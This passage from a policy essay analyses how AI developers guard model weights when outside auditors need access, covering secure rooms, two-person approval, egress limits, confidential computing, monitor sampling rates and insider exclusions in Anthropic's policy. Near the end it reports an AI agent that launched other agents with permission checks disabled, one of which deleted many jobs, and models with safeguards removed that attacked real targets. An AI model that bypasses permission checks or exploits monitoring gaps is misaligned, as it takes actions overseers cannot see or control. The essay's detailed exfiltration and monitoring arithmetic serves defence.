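| Tracing a leak | A few dozen possible culprits, but no publicly known test | One firm named after seven weeks in 2012; none named in 2025 |

The two methods suit different kinds of secret. Microsoft's partners need a flaw's details only briefly, and those details lose most of their value once customers install the repair. A reading room would protect the details poorly, because a skilled engineer can remember them. Model weights are too large to memorize and stay valuable for much longer, so keeping them in one place is worth considerable effort.

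Sending files out is sometimes better because it is faster. If an evaluator finds that a model can break into a common kind of server, the server's maker has to know quickly, and its engineers should not have to wait six months for clearance to read the report. Microsoft's 2025 restriction is a useful compromise in such cases, because defenders can learn from a written warning what to protect without receiving a working attack.

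### A secure room for model auditors

After LLaMA and miqu leaked, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed an arrangement for AI audits similar to the one at Banbury. They expected developers to react to such leaks by letting outsiders query models only through an interface, which they thought too restrictive because auditors need white-box access to search thoroughly for inputs that make a model misbehave. Such a search uses gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the model's output. How often an audit needs that much access is still in dispute, as the experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed.

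Volkov and colleagues suggested using a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), the kind of room where intelligence agencies read secret papers. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, walls block sound and radio signals, guards stand at the door, and staff regularly check for devices left behind. Auditors could work freely with the model inside but carry nothing out. They also describe a cheaper version, a laptop with no usable ports that connects only to the developer's research system. The company could watch for odd behaviour and lock the machine remotely.

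Both versions limit a thief to what a person can see on a screen and type on a keyboard. A screen showing 10,000 characters of the weights file, at half a byte each, would display about 5 kilobytes. Someone photographing one such screen every second would need more than twelve years to record a two-terabyte model. A cleverer thief might be faster, so the room should ban cameras and the developer should notice anyone who keeps displaying raw weights. A laptop user can bring a phone, so the laptop is better suited to analysis that shows results than to work that shows the weights.

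The room should contain screens but not the weights. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and the room connects to them by a private line, auditors can calculate gradients without creating another copy to guard. This would also avoid putting a rack of expensive AI chips in every room. Protected hardware, which the next section covers, could reduce the number of people who have to be trusted at the servers.

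Auditors also have to bring software in and take results out. Banbury's staff could develop some tools away from the building, and AI auditors could do the same if someone checked the programs before they were brought in. A cap of 10 megabytes a day on outgoing files would leave room for notes, charts and the kind of compressed activity data that Goyal and colleagues used. Copying out a two-terabyte model at that rate would take about 548 years. Someone would still have to read the outgoing files to catch anything like a list of security holes.

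Auditors using the room would also face Huawei's problem with builds, which was showing that the inspected version was the one in use. This is easier to solve for weights, because the digital fingerprint of the audited weights should exactly match that of the weights on the public service. Auditors would still have to check that the developer took the public service's fingerprint from the model customers actually use, and that any filters and hidden instructions around the model are the same in the audit as in the public service.

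### Objections to the room

Volkov and colleagues concede that a secure room would cost money to build and maintain and would inconvenience auditors, but they leave the estimates for later. They ask whether working there would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. The Banbury centre is only a rough guide to the cost. CorpSignals, which warns that its figures may be inaccurate, puts the centre's turnover above £36 million, or more than £900,000 a year for each of the 39 people who worked there in 2020. Much of that presumably paid for skilled staff and telecoms equipment, and a room with screens would need far less.

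There would also be few models to inspect. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues, so a handful of shared rooms could probably serve a whole country's evaluators. Universities that already have secure rooms could lend them.

Location is harder to solve. Most of the leading American developers are in California, while many evaluators and officials work in London, Washington or Brussels. Volkov and colleagues would put rooms near AI companies and universities, which would help researchers in those places, but others would have to fly. A remote room would also need a secure line to the developer, and a foreign government might not accept a line that ran through another country. The laptop avoids most of the travel but gives weaker protection.

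Auditors in a room without an internet connection also could not use another company's model to help with the reading. The developer could supply its own model, as OpenAI did for METR, but the auditors would then rely on the audited company's product to find that company's faults. For important findings, they could check a sample by hand or bring in an openly published model, which is weaker but independent.

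The most important objection is that the developer would be watching its own auditor. Security depends on recording who looked at what, but the same records would show the developer which behaviours the auditor was testing. They would be as useful to the developer as the secret inspection lists were to KPMG. Volkov and colleagues do not address this problem, and their anomaly detection would make it worse.

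To protect its weights, a developer needs to know how much data is leaving, whether an account is behaving strangely and which people are in the room, but it does not need to see the auditor's questions. A host that neither side controls could keep the detailed records and pass on only those facts, releasing the rest if a leak occurred. The developer would have to trust the host, which would hold records of audits at several rival companies.

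Banbury used annual audits and a board chaired by GCHQ to stop Huawei from controlling its inspectors, and the board was satisfied with the result. But a host can hinder inspectors without spying on them. In 2020 the hardware for six of the centre's nine requests arrived late, a problem that auditors had also reported in earlier years. A contractual matter that year also limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. An auditor who works in a developer's room would need a contract that sets a deadline for every request and lets the auditor choose freely what to test.

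## Controls on the weights themselves

A room with screens keeps auditors away from the weights file, but somebody still has to store the file, copy it to new machines and load it into the chips that run the model. The controls on that work determine what a dishonest evaluator, or a thief with an auditor's login, could do. Anthropic is a useful example because it has published a list of its controls and said which thieves they are not meant to stop.

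Anthropic grades its safeguards on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, which is separate from RAND's scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced the third level, ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 both makes the model harder to misuse and protects its weights from theft.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report with an appendix on weight security. The appendix lists ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog:

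- Four concern logins: a second person's approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, a rule that only authorised devices may connect, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts.
- Four restrict machines and networks: computers run only approved programs, the network is split into separate parts, cloud storage can hold files only in permitted places, and the system rejects powerful commands from unapproved locations.
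- The last two are an egress limit and central monitoring for unusual activity.

Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six. The redaction is reasonable, since a thief could use the caveats to decide where to start. But anyone who receives the full version learns where the defences are weak, and METR has already reviewed parts of the report using a private copy.

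Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to invited users, but according to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ only in the filters around them. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

### Fewer people, for less time

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) set out plans to end standing access to the weights. Anyone who needed the weights would request temporary access, give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and wait for a colleague to approve it. The permission would cover only what the task required. Researchers would get tools that let them work on a model without opening the weights file.

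The best protection against an outsider is to give them no access to the weights, and none of the evaluations described so far required a copy. Shortening the list of people with access also reduces the risk from everyone else. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the invented figure from the first section, a list of 80 people has a 33% chance of at least one compromise, and a list of 20 has about 10%. The count has to include the people who administer the storage, the cloud company's staff and anyone who can grant access. It also has to be repeated, because the NSA's count of privileged users rose again after the agency reported a cut.

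Time limits work best against stolen and forgotten accounts. With them, someone who opens the weights for two hours a month has access for only 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.3%. At any other time, a thief with that person's login would need a colleague to approve a request. Logins that expire after an hour add a smaller obstacle, since an hour at 1 gigabit per second is enough to copy 450 gigabytes, less than a quarter of a two-terabyte file. Time limits do less against a dishonest person with a genuine reason to open the file, who can choose when to copy it.

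Hardware keys and approved devices do little against a dishonest authorised person, who has both. Allowing only approved programs to run does hinder such a person, but it also hinders honest evaluators, who often write their own analysis tools. Someone outside the team under evaluation should approve those tools, so that the team does not learn what the evaluator plans to test.

### Two people instead of one

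Two-person authorisation changes the arithmetic more than any cut in the list that a developer could easily make. If a thief needs two compromised people out of 80, the chance of having them is one minus the chance that nobody is compromised and the chance that exactly one person is:

1 − 0.995^80 − 80 × 0.005 × 0.995^79

The chance that nobody is compromised is about 67% and the chance that exactly one person is compromised is about 27%, which leaves a 6% chance that two or more are. The rule cuts the risk from 33% to 6% without removing anyone from the list.

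The real figure could be lower. The calculation counts any two people compromised in the same year, although the developer might catch the first before the second is compromised. It also assumes that any two people could work together, but the developer could require the approver to come from another team.

The risk could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that an honest approver always refuses a bad request, while in practice approvers are busy and requests look alike. If an honest colleague approved one bad request in five, the 27% of years with a single compromised person would add about 5 percentage points and bring the total to about 11%. Anthropic's plans therefore ask for a written reason, which gives the approver something to check.

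The calculation also assumes that people are compromised independently. In the first section's example, the list has 50 employees and 30 auditors from one firm, whose shared server has a 5% yearly chance of a break-in that compromises all 30 auditors. If any two people on the list can open the weights, that break-in alone is enough to expose them, and the total yearly chance of exposure is about 7.5%. If every approval must come from a developer employee, the chance falls to about 3.6%. A developer that gives several people from one outside firm access to the weights should never let them approve each other's requests.

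The rule covers only the approved way to get the weights. An engineer who could change the program that loads the weights might not need to ask for them. Anthropic's plans therefore require a second person to review changes to the code that runs its services.

### How long a copy takes

An egress limit slows theft because the weights file is large. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so the time to send it in seconds is 16 trillion divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The second column of times is for a copy quantised to a quarter of the size.

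| Speed of the connection | Full file, 2 terabytes | Quantised copy, 0.5 terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At the top speed, a theft that began after work would be over before morning. At 10 megabits per second, the security team would have two or three weeks to notice. But the extra time helps only if someone is monitoring. METR took three weeks to notice that an intruder was using its stolen key, and an intruder at the OCC read mailboxes for 21 months.

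These times apply only to copies that cross the network, not to a portable drive like the one Peter Williams used. A developer also has to block portable drives on the machines that can read the weights and control physical access to those machines. The cap must apply to total outgoing traffic, because ten connections at 10 megabits per second each would carry the full file out in under two days.

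The developer's own traffic limits how low the cap can go. A service producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send customers 32 megabits per second, so a total cap of 10 megabits per second would cut off their answers. Staff also have to move the weights to new data centres, and a company that releases models every few weeks cannot wait 18.5 days for each copy. It needs a faster route for approved transfers, which makes those transfers the best time to steal the weights. Requiring two people to open that route, and closing it automatically when the transfer ends, would remove most of that risk.

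### Encryption while the model runs

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk and while they cross a network, but a chip has to calculate with the real numbers. An ordinary computer therefore decrypts the weights into its memory, where anyone with full control of the machine can read them. Confidential computing is a way of closing that gap with special chips. RAND's 2024 study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, recommends it for protecting weights in use. It works in four steps:

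1. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software on it and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip.
2. A separate server, run by the developer, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the server sends the key that unlocks the weights, in a form that only that chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators cannot open.

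This is the only one of these controls aimed at an outsider who runs the machine, such as an administrator at a cloud company or an official at an agency that hosts a model. It would also let an evaluator use the machine without being able to read the weights file.

Encryption in use moves the trust to other people, including whoever keeps the list of approved software. That person can approve a program that releases the weights, so changes to the list need two-person authorisation as well. An approved program may also contain a flaw. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the chips that support encryption in use, especially against attackers who can physically handle the machine. Anthropic's August list of ten controls does not include it, though a public list need not be complete.

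For a military host, the key server conflicts with the White House memorandum of June 2026, because the developer could switch off the model by withholding the key. The agency would have to hold the key itself, and the chip would then no longer protect the weights from the agency's own staff.

### Logs, decoys and three late discoveries

Anthropic's 2024 plans include central security logs, automatic alerts, manual review of access to the weights, and decoys such as fake weights files. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so almost every alarm is worth investigating. A decoy might catch a curious evaluator of the kind who spread LLaMA, but someone who works with the weights every day would probably know which file was real.

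Three incidents in Anthropic's August report show how much detection depends on what the logs cover. In each case, either the problem lasted for months or something other than Anthropic's monitoring seems to have revealed it.

The first seems to be the incident that Bloomberg reported in April, when unauthorized people used Mythos Preview. Anthropic says a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned of this from an outside tip. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip. The route had been open for several weeks, but nobody took the weights.

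The second lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people at outside companies were rating models' answers, and Anthropic had turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons for all of them. The same setting turned off the log of what the filters would have caught, and a log that can be turned off this way gives little protection against anyone who can change the setting. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

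In the third case, an employee gave an open-ended task to an AI agent on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of these agents. The company found out because the jobs disappeared, which would not have happened if the agent had copied something instead. Anthropic says it has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or every use of those computers.

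The last case matters for outside evaluators because they also rely on agents, which act with their users' permissions. In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking task 122 times with several models whose safeguards it had removed, and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of the runs, the models took action against real targets. An honest, careful evaluator's agent could therefore still try something on a developer's network that nobody asked for. Two-person authorisation should count a person and all their agents as one person, because otherwise an agent could approve its owner's request.

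Anthropic checks some kinds of internal AI use completely and others hardly at all. For one kind of traffic, its monitor reads 0.2% of requests. If it picks them at random, the chance that it reads at least one of a person's requests is 18% after 100 requests and reaches 50% after about 350. These monitors look for misbehaving AI, which generates far too much text to read in full. Access to the weights file should be rare enough for people to review every instance.

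All this is public because Anthropic chose to publish it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, thezvi (2026) formed a moderately better opinion of the company, assuming it had not quietly left out the worst.

### The insiders Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to the policy as quoted by AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of AI companies' safety plans. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with similar resources.

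Anthropic's policy also excluded some insiders. Until May 2025 it explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working under a foreign government's control. On 14 May, version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because the policy defined it by access, not skill. Basic insiders had neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights, while sophisticated insiders had permanent access or could request temporary access. An unskilled engineer who was allowed to request access would therefore count as sophisticated, but a skilled hacker in the accounts department who could not get such access would not. Anthropic promised strong controls only against basic insiders.

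Critics objected that Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month that it first applied it to a model. They also objected to how many people the definition might cover. Hundreds of engineers could be able to request access. Anthropic also runs its models on computers owned by other companies, some of which build rival models. If those companies' executives and administrators count as insiders with access, the standard does not commit Anthropic to stopping a competitor from taking its weights.

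Anthropic could reasonably answer the second objection by treating any copy a cloud company makes as theft, since the company may be allowed to run a machine without being allowed to copy what is on it. But the policy did not settle the point clearly. Anthropic's best defence against the first objection is that no developer can honestly guarantee to stop a skilled engineer who works on the weights, and that a narrower promise it can keep is more useful. That defence would be stronger if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

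The exclusion makes the standard weaker than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. Two-person approval and the egress limit still apply to everyone, including insiders, but Anthropic does not promise that they would stop someone with this kind of access.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, introducing regular risk reports and security goals that it described as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Its August report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws, and said that no frontier developer could yet withstand them.

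### Which outsiders count as insiders

The 2025 policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it was meant to stop, and never mentioned directors, auditors or embedded evaluators. Read literally, its definitions of insiders do not cover people on another organisation's payroll. The sensible reading is to apply the test of access to everyone who has an account, which gives these results:

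| Person | Access to the systems that process weights | Result under the 2025 definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Director | None, unless also an engineer | Basic insider, so in scope |
| Auditor of documents and controls | None | Basic insider, so in scope |
| Evaluator who queries a model through an interface | Sees only what the model returns | Basic insider, so in scope |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on whether the account can request the weights | In scope if it can't, out of scope if it can |
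| Cloud company's administrator | Controls machines that hold the weights | Disputed |
| Official on a government computer with its own copy | Complete, for some officials | Unclear, because the agency controls the computer |

If the accounts that Anthropic gives to embedded evaluators at Accenture or METR could ever request access to the weights, as some employees' accounts can, those evaluators would join the group that the standard does not promise to stop. This change could happen without anyone noticing. Anthropic could prevent it by stating in each contract that no evaluator's account may request access to the weights, and by enforcing that rule with a technical block.

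Directors are in scope for theft of the weights file, but they may learn a good deal about how to steal it. An April 2026 change to the policy requires Anthropic to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The trust can also ask for outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. These are useful checks on the company, but they also increase the number of people who could learn about the six redacted caveats.

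### Other developers and the December ratings

Other companies publish less that can be compared directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks from their models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its policy, according to AI Lab Watch, recommends about SL4 for models that can do AI research almost without people, and about SL3 for slightly less capable models. AI Lab Watch criticized the policy for describing the measures as recommendations and giving no details of how the company would reach those levels. Anthropic's list of ten controls is more specific, even with the redactions.

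On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

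The coverage focused on Chinese hackers, whom SL3 is not designed to stop. The greater concern for outside access is that a company that falls short of SL3 may not reliably stop a dishonest employee, or an evaluator with an employee's access. The published accounts do not explain which parts of SL3 either company lacks, so the gap could be unrelated to insiders.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outside assessor can overlook a control that works or fail to notice that a control exists only on paper. The rating could therefore be too low or too high. But it is consistent with Anthropic's August report, in which the company conceded that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers.

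A better rating would need an assessor with inside access, and Anthropic already gives METR such access to study the risks of its models. The external auditors that the White House accord requires could do the rating. Their findings on the ten controls should stay on Anthropic's computers, and they should publish only the level the company had reached and the date.

Anthropic expects the task to become harder. According to ai.rud.is, the August report gives three reasons. The company keeps adding computers from different suppliers, some with weaker security than others. Models, and therefore the attackers who use them, are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic makes it harder to imitate its models by collecting their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

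Rosen suggested to the *Financial Times* that the companies cut their systems off from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Each measure would slow model development, which helps explain why companies have not gone further. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them to do more.

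Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that both companies have begun to recruit from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Such recruits know how spies approach an employee, which few engineers do. They will also need wide access to logs and investigations. They should be subject to the same two-person rule as everyone else, since Peter Williams had also worked in signals intelligence.
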